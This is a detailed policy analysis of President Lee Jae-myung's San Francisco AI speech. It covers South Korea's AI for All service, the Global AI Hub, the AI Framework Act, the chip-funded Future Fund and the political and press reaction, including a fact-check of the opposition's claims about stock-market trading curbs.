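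Nam's figures work out to about 72,000 daily users per processor, and the ministry's to 5,000. The ministry allows about 14 times as much computing for each person, which is probably closer to what the service will need. Nam warned that the estimate assumed an efficient model and short, simple questions, and some Korean companies are building models about seven times as large as the one in the calculation. An agent that works through a benefit application would also use far more tokens than a chatbot answering a question.

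Computing power could be scarcest in the first weeks. For 2026 the government offered up to 512 processors, enough to serve about 2.6 million people a day at the ministry's ratio. Kakao alone wants 5 million monthly users by December. Many monthly users won't come every day, and the companies have to contribute computing power of their own, so this may be enough. But a surge of curious users on launch day could easily exceed the capacity.

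The government intends to support the infrastructure for five years, according to *'모두의 AI' 본격 시동···"전 국민 '1인 1에이전트' 시대 만들 것"* (김, 2026). Funding may become a problem later if the service becomes popular, because the state will have to spend more each year or let the companies earn more from advertisements and paid features.

### What is in it for American AI companies?

Lee presented AI for All to the American executives as a source of demand. His science ministry had explained three days earlier that the rules leave very little of that demand to American model developers.

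At least half of the AI the service uses must come from models that Korean companies developed independently, and at least another 30 percent from other companies' Korean models. *'모두의 AI' 국산 모델이 원칙·외산은 필요 최소로…10개 컨소 참여 전망* (박, 2026) reported the combined minimum of 80 percent. The companies may use foreign models only where no Korean model is adequate, such as for very hard reasoning, and bidders scored higher if they used more Korean AI. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore supply at most a fifth of the AI the service uses. Nvidia benefits much more, because the Korean models run on its processors.

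The government wants to rely less on foreign services, which can raise prices or shut down without South Korea's consent, as Koh (2026) explained in *Public service 'AI for Everyone' set for launch within this year*. At the cabinet meeting on 1 December, Lee added a security reason. Citing a breach involving Anthropic's Claude Mythos, he said, "Our data should be managed by us, utilised by us."

That is hard to reconcile with the test bed, where he had invited foreign companies to improve their systems in Korean workplaces. The two policies could be compatible if the government closely guarded citizens' records and let manufacturers decide what to do with factory data, but Lee did not make that distinction in San Francisco.

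AI for All has clearer data rules than the test bed. The operators may use people's data to improve the service if those people consent, or after removing anything that identifies them. They store the data and are responsible for leaks, while the ministry has promised to watch closely. Lee suggested a "data dividend", an economic benefit for people who share records of how they use AI. The government was considering this along with vouchers to attract users, according to Edaily's *'모두의 AI' 15일 출격…바우처·데이터 배당 검토* (2026).

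### Do South Koreans adopt AI fastest?

The government estimates that about 23 million people, or 44.5 percent of the population, use generative AI. Most of them already rely on foreign services such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, according to Nam.

This is a high share, but probably not the highest in the world. Microsoft estimated that 30.7 percent of working-age South Koreans used AI in the second half of 2025, which put the country 18th, behind the United Arab Emirates in first place with 64 percent. Microsoft bases its estimates on activity on its own products, so they may miss people who use AI in other ways. Estimates depend heavily on the method, as the gap between Microsoft's figure and the government's shows.

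South Korea does better on the speed of adoption. It had been 25th in Microsoft's ranking six months earlier, and its rise was among the largest. So Lee's claim that South Koreans are the fastest adopters is plausible if he meant how fast use is growing, but wrong on this measure if he meant how many people use AI.

Companies' use of AI is harder to compare, because surveys define it differently. The best evidence in Lee's favour is South Korea's use of industrial robots, which predates the AI boom. Its manufacturers have long had more robots per worker than those of any other country. In 2023 they had 1,012 for every 10,000 workers, more than twice the Chinese figure, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Most of these robots repeat programmed movements and don't use much AI, but physical AI is much easier to introduce in a factory that already has robots, sensors and engineers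 to look after them.

AI for All might gain more users than it adds to the national figure, because someone who switches from ChatGPT to Kakao's service already uses generative AI. A better measure is how many of the roughly 28 million people who don't use generative AI start doing so.

### What is the Global AI Hub?

The Global AI Hub is supposed to be a campus in South Korea where staff of international organisations work together on problems such as climate change, disease, hunger and unemployment. They would run joint projects, test AI systems and discuss policies and standards.

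South Korea signed letters of intent with six United Nations bodies in Geneva in March 2026. Senior officials from nine international organisations attended a ceremony in May, and five multilateral development banks, which lend to poorer countries, said they wanted to take part. These figures come from an ETNews column that is enthusiastic about the project, *유엔 글로벌 AI 허브, 대한민국이 설계하는 'AI 시대의 제네바'* (2026). The UN bodies' letters, like the companies' in July, probably don't oblige them to send staff or money.

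Funding for the hub was still small. In April the National Assembly approved 500 million won (about $340,000) for choosing a site, ETNews reported in June, which is enough for a study but not for a campus. The science ministry also included the hub in its 2027 budget proposal, in a 1.17 trillion won category that also covers AI universities and graduate schools, so the hub would receive only part of that sum.

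Bae told ministers and vice-ministers from about 50 countries in October that the hub would launch soon, according to 박 (2026) in *배경훈 "글로벌AI 허브 곧 출범"...50개국 앞에서 국제협력 구상 제시*. The campus will take longer, and Incheon, which wants to host it, expects the government to invite bids in December, receive proposals in January and choose a site around February 2027, according to 김 (2026) in *인천시, '글로벌 AI 허브' 유치 본격화…다음달 16일 AI 협의체 출범*.

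Incheon's bid would connect the hub with the test bed. The city is offering its airport, port and logistics sites for AI trials, and it wants local companies to sell the successful systems abroad.

Two other projects have similar names. The Asia-Pacific AI Hub grew out of the 2025 Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, which South Korea hosted. ETNews reported in July that the government was planning it separately. The Korea-Africa Hub is a joint project with the African Development Bank. The bank's president, Sidi Ould Tah, and South Korea's finance minister, Koo Yun-cheol, signed a letter of intent in Seoul on 9 September, according to allAfrica's *Korea, African Development Bank Sign Deal to Launch Joint Ai Hub* (2026).

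President Lee did not name the countries that the Global AI Hub would serve. The hub's subjects suggest that it would serve developing countries, and in October the finance ministry spoke of a global "AI basic society" in which no country falls behind, as reported in The Korea Herald's *Finance minister pledges support for global 'AI basic society'* (2026). South Korea may start with India and Southeast Asia, where Chanlett-Avery and Lee found that it focuses most of its efforts in the developing world.

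### How equal would the partnerships be?

What South Korea has offered its partners so far looks more like ordinary development aid than the "horizontal partnerships" Lee promised.

The Korea-Africa Hub is meant to help African countries develop, adopt and pay for AI. South Korea provides technology and money to meet African countries' needs, and those countries offer it future customers. The Global AI Hub will be in South Korea, at a site the government will choose from bids by Korean cities.

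Involving international organisations makes the arrangement somewhat more equal. African governments hold most of the votes in the African Development Bank, so they should have more influence over a joint hub than over a programme South Korea ran alone. UN bodies also answer to all their member states. Chanlett-Avery and Lee add that South Korea went from receiving aid to giving it, which makes it a powerful example for developing economies.

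South Korea's policy at home suggests a stricter test of whether a partnership is horizontal in Lee's sense. Lee wants Korean models to serve Korean citizens and the country to manage its own data, and another country could reasonably want the same. If it gets a chatbot in its own language that runs on a Korean company's model and sends data to that company, it will depend on South Korea much as South Korea now depends on the United States. A horizontal partnership would have to let the other country keep control of its data and, where it can afford to, build or own the model.

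Lee's offers to train people and help develop local AI don't rule out local ownership. But a Korean company hoping to sell its model abroad has little reason to help its customers replace that model.

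## What did the speech offer on safe AI and on sharing its gains?

Lee's fourth pledge contained almost nothing new on safety and no plan for sharing AI's gains. His government had already gone further on both at home. South Korea has a law that covers very large AI models, and 19 days before the speech the presidential office had announced a fund to invest the extra tax revenue from the chip boom. Lee mentioned the law briefly and did not mention the fund.

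### What did Lee say about safety?

The word "safe" appears once in the official English text. Lee said he hoped to share South Korea's efforts to ensure that "safe, trustworthy AI systems are practically deployed" in industry and daily life. He also invited other countries to work towards "harmonious coexistence and joint growth between humans and AI", but he didn't say what might threaten that goal.

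Lee did not use the word "risk" in the speech, and he said nothing about catastrophic accidents, terrorists using AI to make weapons, or people losing control of a very capable system. He proposed no limits on the most advanced models and no tests that developers would have to pass before releasing them. The only "safeguard" he mentioned was the domestic chip supply chain.

The subject was relevant to his audience, since Altman and Amodei run companies that build some of the most capable models. Lee probably left it out because he was there to attract investment.

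On 6 November, his government's National AI Strategy Committee approved seven task forces, including one on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The superintelligence task force has until June 2027 to find ten ways to strengthen the national action plan, according to 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*. This commits the government to planning for such systems, but not to restricting them.

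### What does the AI Framework Act require?

The National Assembly combined 19 bills into the AI Framework Act and passed it on 26 December 2024, during the martial law crisis. The law professor Kyoungjin Choi writes in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* that both main parties overwhelmingly supported it. The act took effect on 22 January 2026. South Korea was the second place to pass a comprehensive AI law, after the European Union, but it describes itself as the first to put one into force because the EU is phasing its law in.

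Much of the Act promotes the AI industry, for example through research funding, data and training. Its main duties for companies cover three kinds of AI:

| Kind of AI | What it covers | What companies must do |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact AI | Systems that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights in certain areas, such as healthcare, hiring, lending, public services and school assessment | Tell users in advance; manage risks; protect users; let a person supervise and intervene; keep records |
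| Generative AI | Systems that produce text, images, sound or video | Tell users in advance; label what the AI produces; clearly disclose realistic fakes |
| High-performance AI | Very large models, trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations | Find and reduce risks throughout the model's life; monitor safety incidents; report to the science ministry |

Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that companies must also "make efforts" to assess how high-impact AI affects fundamental rights before they put it into a product. This is weaker than requiring the assessment. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that the Act's categories can overlap, so a very large model that a hospital uses for diagnosis could fall under two sets of rules.

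The threshold of 10²⁶ calculations is very high. Engineers estimate the calculations needed to train a model by multiplying its number of parameters by the number of training tokens, and then by six. A model with 500 billion parameters would reach the threshold after about 33 trillion tokens. Training it would take 10,000 of Nvidia's B200 processors roughly four months.

A threshold of this kind is easy to measure but only a rough guide to danger. Developers keep finding ways to get better models from the same amount of computing, so a newer model below the line may be more capable than an older one above it. The Act also lets companies train and release models above the line, as long as they manage the risks.

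The fines are small. The ministry would normally order a company to correct a problem first, and fines for persistent violations cannot exceed 30 million won (about $22,000), according to Digital Watch's *South Korea sets the global standard for frontier AI regulation*. The EU can fine a company up to 7 percent of its worldwide revenue for the most serious violations. In South Korea, an order to suspend service would hurt a large company much more than the fine.

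### How did the law work in its first year?

The science ministry spent 2026 advising companies rather than punishing them. According to the International Trade Administration, it set a grace period of at least a year during which it would generally postpone investigations and fines. Exceptions included deaths and human rights violations. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* also lists damage to the nation as an exception.

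The duties still apply. The ministry refused requests to suspend them and promised flexible enforcement instead, according to Yoo (2025), *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*. A company that fails to label its AI-generated images is therefore breaking the law but is unlikely to be fined before late January 2027. The ministry could extend the grace period, as Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reported.

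The government can change much of the law's effect without going back to parliament. An enforcement decree adds detail to the Act, ministry notices add detail to the decree, and non-binding guidelines give companies checklists and examples, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. The 10²⁶ threshold, for instance, is in the decree.

Parliament has changed the Act too. The Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) records that the government promulgated an amended version on 20 January 2026, two days before the law took effect. Further changes came into force on 21 July, three days before Lee's speech. Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…'세계 두 번째' 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) reported that public bodies must now consider AI products and services first when buying, and that the state must support people who have trouble using AI. Neither change tightened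 the safety rules.

Many more changes could follow. Members of parliament and the government proposed 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, up from 170 in the previous parliament's four years. In November the strategy committee decided that ministries should normally amend existing laws before writing new ones, and clarify companies' duties before adding more. It made an exception for defence and national security, which the Act does not cover.

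### What do the law's critics say?

Companies complain most about uncertainty. Whether a system counts as high-impact depends on its use and how serious the risk is, and neither is always clear. At a seminar on 16 November, Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, asked whether the rules for lending also cover insurance premiums or automated investing, and whether those for hiring cover other personnel decisions. Human involvement doesn't settle whether a system is high-impact, because a bank employee may simply follow the AI's score.

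The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank that usually favours light regulation, thinks the problem is in the Act itself. Its *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) argues that the Act defines AI systems too broadly and that its triggers for regulation are too blunt. ITIF wants parliament to limit the law to systems that create new problems.

The ministry has answered these complaints with guidelines and a help desk that tells companies whether the law applies to them. These should help with ordinary cases, but they wouldn't resolve ITIF's objection, because a guideline can't change a definition in the Act.

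Other critics think the law is too weak. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* argues that the government has delayed the law's consequences and narrowed its reach. It quotes documents in which the ministry expected the grace period to have an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium".

Amazon's AWS, by contrast, praised South Korea's focus on guidance in the first year as a useful example for other countries, according to 심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*. AWS sells AI services in South Korea, so it benefits from lenient enforcement. A year of guidance is still reasonable for a new law with unclear terms, but it will be harder to defend if the ministry keeps extending it.

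A more serious criticism is that the Act may not protect the people whom AI affects most. Kang gave the example of a bank that builds its own AI to screen loan applications. Because the bank provides customers with loans rather than AI, it might argue that the Act does not apply to it. Applicants might then never learn that an AI had assessed them, and they would find it hard to challenge the result. Kang said the law should rule out this reading, but did not say the reading was correct (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*).

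Human rights groups including Minbyun, an association of progressive lawyers, had made a similar point in January. They said the "users" the law protects are often the hospitals and banks that use AI, rather than their patients and customers. They also objected that the law does not ban any kind of AI.

At the November seminar, Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly Research Service, added that the Act contains too little on compensation. If an AI agent causes harm after a long series of steps, the victim may not know whether the developer or the company running the agent was at fault. Jeong wanted companies to keep records that let investigators reconstruct what happened. But he also said the government should study the costs of new rules before introducing them.

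Under the principles it adopted ten days before the seminar, the government will legislate quickly if AI misuse creates a real danger to people's lives or basic rights and existing laws can't deal with it. This would do little for the loan applicant, whose problem is that an existing duty is unclear. Clarifying that duty would help banks as well as their customers.

### What is the AI Universal Basic Society?

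Lee's idea of an AI Universal Basic Society grew out of his long campaign for a universal basic income, which is paid without a means test or work requirement.

As mayor of Seongnam, a city near Seoul, Lee introduced a "youth dividend" in 2016 for 24-year-old residents, paid in vouchers for local shops. As governor of Gyeonggi, the province around Seoul, he extended the idea in 2019, giving 24-year-olds 1 million won a year. In his unsuccessful 2022 presidential campaign, he promised to gradually raise payments to 1 million won a year for every citizen.

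After that defeat he spoke more often of a "basic society", which would guarantee people a decent life through income, housing, healthcare, education and other services. The idea is broader than a basic income but less definite, because a government can claim to be building a basic society without paying everyone an income.

Lee connected the idea with AI before he became president. In March 2025 he imagined a Korean company as successful as Nvidia, with the public owning 30 percent of it. He suggested that people might then not have to rely so heavily on taxes. His opponents accused him of wanting to take over private companies.

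In San Francisco, Lee returned to the broader version, promising to guarantee rights such as education and healthcare "even more soundly". South Koreans already have a constitutional right to education and nearly universal health insurance, and he didn't say whether "more soundly" would mean cheaper treatment, better schools or a legal right to use AI. The free service under AI for All is the most concrete part so far.

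### How does the future fund work?

The government's largest plan for sharing the gains from AI is a fund called 미래대응기금, which English-language reports call the Future Fund or Future Response Fund. Lee's chief of staff, Kang Hoon-sik, presented it on 5 July as a way to invest the tax revenue from the chip boom and respond to growing inequality. According to *South Korea plans future fund fueled by chip boom* (Connor, 2026), he called it "a cornerstone" of Lee's goal of making South Korea irreplaceable.

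Lee himself promoted the fund on 13 July, saying it would invest in future industries, young people, the regions and education, and return the resulting gains to all citizens, according to *李 "반도체 추가세수로 '미래대응기금' 신설…4대 분야 집중 투자"* (문, 2026). Eleven days later he told the executives in San Francisco only that South Korea was considering a new model of distribution. He may have considered the fund a domestic budget matter, or had something more ambitious in mind.

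The fund receives two kinds of money. "Windfall revenue" is tax revenue above its long-term trend, which the government calculates from the past ten years. "Excess revenue" is tax revenue above the official forecast. Suppose the trend is 300 trillion won, the government forecasts 450 trillion and it collects 480 trillion. The budgeted windfall is 150 trillion won, and the excess is 30 trillion.

In September the government proposed a fund of 162.3 trillion won, nearly all of it windfall revenue. The Korea Herald's *Future Fund expected to set sail with more than W200tr* (2026) reported that another 39.2 trillion won of excess revenue would bring the total to 201.5 trillion won, or about $151 billion. That is about a quarter of the 2027 national budget.

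Most of the money will stay in reserve at first. 임 (2026), in *201.5조 '미래대응기금' 닻 올렸지만…2029년 초과세수 끊기면 나랏빚 우려*, put the reserve at 129.2 trillion won and gave this breakdown of the 39 trillion that the fund will spend on programmes in 2027:

| Account | Spending in 2027 |
|---|---|
| Growth industries | 13.7 trillion won |
| Regions | 9.8 trillion won |
| Education and talent | 9.0 trillion won |
| Young people | 6.4 trillion won |

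Some of this goes back into AI. The September draft included 5.4 trillion won for AI competitiveness, mostly for computing power. This spending may help the economy grow, but people outside the industry would benefit only indirectly.

### Who would receive the money?

The draft also included about 7 trillion won for seven programmes that give people money or add to their savings. 임 and 이 (2026), in *45조 미래대응기금, AI보다 현금지원에 1.6조 더 쏟았다*, listed them. Parliament later moved at least three of the seven to the general budget or other funds:

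| Programme | Sum in the draft | Recipients | In December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child allowance | 2.93 trillion won | Families, at 200,000 to 300,000 won a month per child; the age limit will rise in stages to 12 | Moved |
| Youth savings accounts | 1.70 trillion won | Young savers, with a government contribution of up to 25 percent | Probably still in the fund |
| Rural basic income | 1.17 trillion won | Residents of 35 rural counties | Probably still in the fund |
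| Birth grants | 0.70 trillion won | New parents | Moved |
| Youth rent support | 0.23 trillion won | Young tenants | Probably still in the fund |
| Marriage grants | 0.17 trillion won | Newly married couples | Moved |
| Children's savings fund | 0.15 trillion won | Children | Probably still in the fund |

The rural programme is closest to Lee's original idea of a basic income. It pays residents of the chosen counties 150,000 won a month in local currency, whatever they earn. The draft raised the number of counties from 17 to 35 and the central government's share of the cost to half. If the payment stays the same, the money would cover about 1.3 million people, less than 3 percent of the population.

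### What are the objections to the fund?

The government expected national tax revenue in 2027 to be almost 50 percent higher than in the original 2026 budget, according to *막대한 세수로 탄생한 미래기금* (이, 2026). People broadly agreed that the state should save some of the money, but disagreed about how to save it, who should control it and what to spend it on.

The opposition People Power Party wanted to use the extra revenue to repay government debt. A presidential official replied that this was "not entirely wrong", but that the state might then have to borrow more than 100 trillion won a year later if revenue fell. 문 (2026) reported the exchange in *靑 "미래대응기금, 책임 있는 재정운용 위해 조성…적재적소 투자"*.

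The reply is weaker than it sounds, because a government that repays 100 trillion won of debt now and borrows it again in 2029 ends up in much the same position as one that saves the money and spends it in 2029. Which is better depends on whether the fund earns more than the interest on the debt, and on whether politicians can resist spending the fund early.

The opposition also called the fund a "reservoir" for getting around parliament, according to 신 (2026) in *미래대응기금 두고 여야 충돌…"재정 안정화 저수지" vs "편법 저수지"*. The presidential office answered that parliament would review the fund like the rest of the budget. But the government could have changed each major item of spending by up to 30 percent without a vote.

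The parties settled both disputes on 2 December. They lowered that limit to 20 percent and allowed the government to repay bonds from the fund's surplus, as The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026) reported. The government still has a lot of discretion, since it can move 800 billion won of a 4 trillion won item without a vote, down from 1.2 trillion.

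Kim Woo-cheol, a professor of taxation at the University of Seoul, argued that the rural basic income is ordinary income support and has little to do with preparing for the future. He would rather spend the money on education and training for the AI era. The government also wanted the fund to spread the benefits of the chip boom across generations, income groups and regions. Kim's criticism is strong if the fund is mainly for growth, but much weaker if it is also for sharing the gains, since cash payments do that most directly.

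The most serious problem is that the revenue is temporary. The National Assembly Budget Office expects windfall revenue in 2027 and 2028 but none in 2029 or 2030. The reserve could pay for programmes at the 2027 level for a little over three years, which fits the presidential office's plan to use the fund for three or four years. But families will expect a child allowance to continue after that.

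Moving the child allowance out of the fund makes this easier to see but doesn't reduce the allowance's cost. Parliament also used the fund's reserve to pay for 4.1 trillion won of additional spending in 2027, including childcare and other recurring benefits.

### Is the fund a new model of distribution?

The fund is new in its size and in saving money from a boom, but it shares the gains in a familiar way, with companies paying tax and the government deciding how to spend it. The fund also depends on chipmakers' profits. If AI made other companies rich while memory prices fell, the fund could run out just as more people needed help.

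The other ideas discussed in 2026 were less developed. The amount of the "data dividend" for people who share their AI records had still not been announced in December. In 2025 Lee had imagined public ownership of successful AI companies, which would give citizens a more direct claim on profits, but he proposed nothing like it in San Francisco.

Payments to every citizen would also be hard to sustain from the fund. Dividing all 201.5 trillion won among roughly 50 million people would give each a single payment of about 4 million won, or $3,000.

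## How was the speech received?

Much of the reaction had little to do with the speech. Politicians argued about the $950 billion of announced deals and Lee being abroad while the stock market was falling. Newspapers praised the ambition and asked for details. The American executives were mostly interested in getting enough chips.

### What did the opposition object to?

Jang Dong-hyuk, leader of the conservative People Power Party, attacked the speech on Facebook on 25 July. He asked why Lee had gone all the way to San Francisco to say such obvious things, and why he was visiting the United States at all when he couldn't handle the tariff talks. Pressian's *장동혁 "李대통령, 뭐하러 미국은 가나?…샌프란시스코서 뻔한 소리"* (2026) quoted the post, in which Jang also said that Lee always used grand words although the economy was barely getting by on semiconductors.

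Jang had a point about the content. Most of the pledges restated policies from February and June, so a Korean who followed the news would have learned little. But Lee was speaking to people he hoped would invest, and an American executive choosing a data centre site may not have known about them.

The complaint about tariffs is a weaker criticism of this event. The American threat of tariffs on chips mattered greatly to Samsung and SK, but nobody on the stage could have lowered the tariffs, because the American government sets them. Jang could have put more emphasis on Lee travelling to the United States without meeting President Trump, which Draudt-Véjares found unusual for a South Korean president.

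Pressian pointed out that Jang had himself made a ten-day trip to the United States before the local elections in June. People criticised that trip too, and the official he met was the chief of staff to an under secretary of state. The trip makes Jang an awkward critic of foreign travel, but it doesn't refute his argument.

Jeong Jeom-sik, the party's leader in the National Assembly, made a different case two days later. He said that Lee's government took the credit when things went well and blamed others when they went badly. He accused it of twisting companies' arms and stealing their achievements, and called the San Francisco declaration the worst example. Lee could have announced it in Seoul, he said, without taking busy chairmen to America for a "bottled-beer party", a reference to the dinner after the summit, where the guests had burgers and beer. Pressian's *정점식 "굳이 바쁜 총수들 대동해 美 가서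 '병맥 파티'했어야 했나?"* (2026) reported the remarks.

Jeong was partly right about the credit, because the memory orders would probably have come without Lee. Nvidia had announced a large data-centre plan with SK Telecom in early June, and customers were competing for memory long before Lee flew to San Francisco.

Lee has a better claim to credit for the data-centre agreements. These depend on permits and grid connections, which the government can speed up, and Amodei asked Lee to do that. A company deciding whether to put a gigawatt of processors in South Korea has good reason to want to hear from the president.

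Jeong's charge that companies were pressured is hard to believe for the chip deals, because SK Hynix would want to sell memory at record prices anyway. It is more plausible for the June plan. Samsung and SK promised to build in the southwest, where the government wanted new industry and power and water supplies were still in doubt. Jeong offered no evidence of pressure in either case.

The two opposition leaders' criticisms also conflicted. Jang wrote that the trip produced only obvious talk, but Jeong's complaint that Lee stole credit from the companies makes sense only if they had achieved something worth claiming.

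### How did the ruling party reply?

On the same morning that Jeong attacked the visit, Han Byung-do, acting leader of Lee's Democratic Party, called it a "brilliant achievement" of pragmatic diplomacy that had put Korean companies at the centre of the AI supply chain.

Han said Lee had turned South Korea's vision for AI into "concrete investment and cooperation", citing Samsung's $200 billion partnership with Broadcom and SK's $750 billion partnership with Nvidia and others. This overstated how firm the agreements were. Lee's policy chief, Kim Yong-bum, had already told reporters that the chip agreements were not an investment.

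Han also described a toast at the dinner, in which Lee called out "we are" in Korean and the guests answered "family" (식구, a word for people who share meals). Han took this as a sign that South Korea and the world's largest technology companies would build the future of AI together. The exchange was friendly, but guests usually join in a host's toast, so it is weak evidence of a partnership.

He then said it was a pity that the opposition was busy dismissing a huge diplomatic success as, in Jang's words, "obvious talk" while leading companies wanted to work with South Korea. He asked both parties to cooperate in the national interest.

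Han defended the trip but hardly defended the speech. The parties argued about supply and who deserved credit for it. In the remarks that Pressian quoted, none of the three politicians discussed AI for All, the Global AI Hub or the AI Universal Basic Society, the three pledges that would most directly affect voters or people abroad.

### Were there really ten days of trading curbs in a row?

Jang opened his post by saying that "sidecars" had been triggered on ten trading days in a row, and that small investors' accounts were melting in a "gambling den" that Lee's government had created.

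A sidecar is a brief restriction on program trading, in which computers place orders for many shares at once. On the KOSPI, South Korea's main stock market, it starts when futures on the 200 leading shares rise or fall by at least 5 percent and stay there for a minute. Program orders in the same direction then stop for five minutes. Private investors can still place ordinary orders (Lee, 2026, *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*). The smaller Kosdaq market has a similar rule.

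A circuit breaker is much stricter. If the KOSPI index itself stays down at least 8 percent for a minute, all trading stops for 20 minutes.

The ten trading days before Jang's post ran from 10 to 24 July, since the exchange was closed on the 17th:

| Trading day | Curb | Direction of prices |
|---|---|---|
| 10 July | Sidecars in both markets | Up |
| 13 July | KOSPI circuit breaker | Down |
| 14 July | Sidecars in both markets | Down |
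| 15 July | Sidecar | Up |
| 16 July | Sidecars in both markets | Down |
| 20 July | Sidecars in both markets | Down |
| 21 July | KOSPI sidecar | Up |
| 22 July | KOSPI sidecar | Up |
| 23 July | Kosdaq sidecar | Up |
| 24 July | Sidecars in both markets | Down |

Jang was right that there was a curb every day, although two of the days need some explanation.

On 13 July the KOSPI fell by more than 8 percent and triggered a circuit breaker, according to Financial News' *Seven of 13 Circuit Breakers Hit This Year* (2026). There may have been no sidecar that day. 성 (2026), in *7월 코스피, 사이드카·서킷브레이커 발동 안된 날 3일뿐"…한탄 쏟아진 '음의 달력'*, counted eight KOSPI sidecars from 1 to 16 July but nine days with some kind of trading curb. The exchange allows only one sidecar a day, so one of the nine days must have had only a circuit breaker, which could be the 13th. A circuit breaker is more serious than a sidecar,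 so a missing sidecar would hardly weaken Jang's point.

On 23 July only the Kosdaq had a sidecar, which Financial News' *KOSDAQ Surges Nearly 5%, Triggering a Buy Sidecar* (2026) reported. The yearly totals confirm that the KOSPI had none that day. Its 20th buy-side sidecar of the year came on 22 July, according to 김's *코스피, 5%대 급등에 매수 사이드카 발동…올 들어 20번째* (2026), and its 21st sell-side one came on 24 July, according to Shin's *KOSPI Struggles to Hold 6,700 Mark* (2026). The total of 41 equals the 37 that 성 counted by 16 July plus four on the other days, which leaves none for 23 July. If Jang meant the KOSPI alone, his streak had a gap that day.

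### Was it a fair criticism of Lee?

Jang left out that prices were rising on half of the ten days, so readers of the Facebook post would probably have thought that prices fell on all ten. *코스피 5%대·코스닥 6% 급등세에 양 시장 매수 사이드카* (김, 2026) attributed the first curb to a surge. Segye Ilbo's *어제는 매수 사이드카, 오늘은 매도 사이드카…춤추는 증시* (2026) called the market "dancing", with a buy-side curb one day and a sell-side curb the next.

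Investors were still losing a lot of money. OTP Bank's *Forty Days of Madness on the South Korean Stock Market* reported that the KOSPI fell 36.9 percent from 18 June to 30 July. The index had risen 101 percent in the first half of the year, more than any other major index in the bank's comparison. People who bought early could therefore still be ahead, but those who bought in June had no earlier gains to offset their losses.

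Swings in both directions can also hurt people who hold leveraged funds, which are designed to double each day's move. Suppose an index falls by 5 percent and then rises by about 5.3 percent, returning to its starting level. A fund that doubles both moves falls from 100 to 90 and recovers only to about 99.5. After five such rounds, the fund has lost about 2.6 percent, though the index is unchanged.

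That loss is small compared with the fall in the market. 성 said people who buy shares with borrowed money face a greater danger. When prices drop sharply, the broker may sell their shares to recover the loan, and they then miss any rebound.

Lee's government may not have been responsible for the market's fall. Financial News' *'Sell-side circuit breaker' sends KOSPI down 4.46% to 6,516* (2026) attributed the drop on 20 July to doubts about whether AI investment would pay off, worries about energy supplies from the Middle East, and falls in large chip stocks and in leveraged products tied to single companies. Shin Se-don, an economist at Sookmyung Women's University, said that a correction was inevitable after such a steep rise and that nobody had complained while the market was rising abnormally.

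Jang's best argument is about the leveraged products. Yang Ji-hwan, head of research at Daishin Securities, called for stricter rules on who may buy them and how widely the funds must diversify, according to Money Today's *Sidecar (futures market circuit breaker) and circuit breaker triggered 83 times* (2026). The state can set such rules, so critics can fairly ask why it didn't tighten them earlier.

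The opposition's two positions on the market are hard to reconcile. Jang blamed the government for the fall, while Jeong credited the earlier rise to chip companies, not the government. Both could be true if loose rules turned a healthy boom into a dangerous one, but neither man argued this.

None of this counts against the Declaration, because the streak began two weeks before Lee's speech and the last of its ten sessions ended before he spoke. Jang's real complaint was that the president should have been dealing with the market at home.

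### How did the newspapers judge it?

Two editorials show how the business-minded part of the Korean press saw the event. Both were favourable, and both treated it as a beginning.

The business daily Financial News was most impressed by the guest list in *U.S. AI Summit Showcases South Korea’s Semiconductor Standing* (26 July 2026). It noted that Altman and Amodei are rivals who disagree about AI models and safety rules, and took their appearance on one stage as proof of the summit's stature. A simpler explanation is that both men need memory chips. Their attendance shows how strong South Korea's position is in a shortage, but it doesn't show that they endorsed Lee's vision.

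The editorial then called on the government for careful trade diplomacy, faster work on power and water, and a move beyond memory chips into data centres, self-driving cars and robots. It also called for South Korea to speak up more in international discussions of AI safety, which was perceptive, since Lee had said so little on the subject to an audience that included the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic.

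In an editorial published a few days later, while Lee was in South America, The Korea Times called the outcome of the two days in San Francisco "unprecedented in both its optics and content" and saw firm political will behind it. But it wanted a detailed blueprint to follow, and it reported calls for specific figures to firm up the MOUs. It also supported longer working hours for some researchers and faster construction of infrastructure.

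The most useful criticism of the speech in either paper was The Korea Times' request for a blueprint explaining how the government would carry out the plans it already had. Jang had complained that Lee said nothing new, which a few new announcements could have fixed.

Pressian, a progressive news site, gave more attention to who benefits from AI. Its headline on the speech paired South Korea as a global AI hub with Lee's search for a new way to distribute AI's gains. Neither of the two editorials mentioned that search. This may reflect what each publication's readers care about, but it also reflects the speech itself, which laid out a large plan for chips and spent only a few sentences on sharing the gains.

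News1's coverage was the most enthusiastic. In *샌프란 AI 선언에 쏠린 눈…이들 손잡으면 독자 'AI 생태계' 가능*, 박기범 (2026) wrote that the companies at the summit could together build a complete AI ecosystem, from chip design to robots. An unnamed person in the industry called the "Korea-US AI alliance" highly symbolic.

The word "alliance" overstates what is in the documents. The companies covered nearly every stage of the business, but most of their agreements were between two firms and many were non-binding. Nvidia, Broadcom, OpenAI and Anthropic have no common plan to build anything, and they compete with one another for customers or scarce chips.

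### What about workers, the environment and digital rights?

Pressian's two reports on the party dispute and the Reuters business report by Cherney and Yang quoted no unions, environmental organisations or digital-rights groups, although these groups have a stake in the plans.

This does not imply approval. Reporters covering a president's trip tend to turn to politicians and executives first. A speech with few details also gives campaigners little specific to oppose, unlike a planned power line or a bill on working hours.

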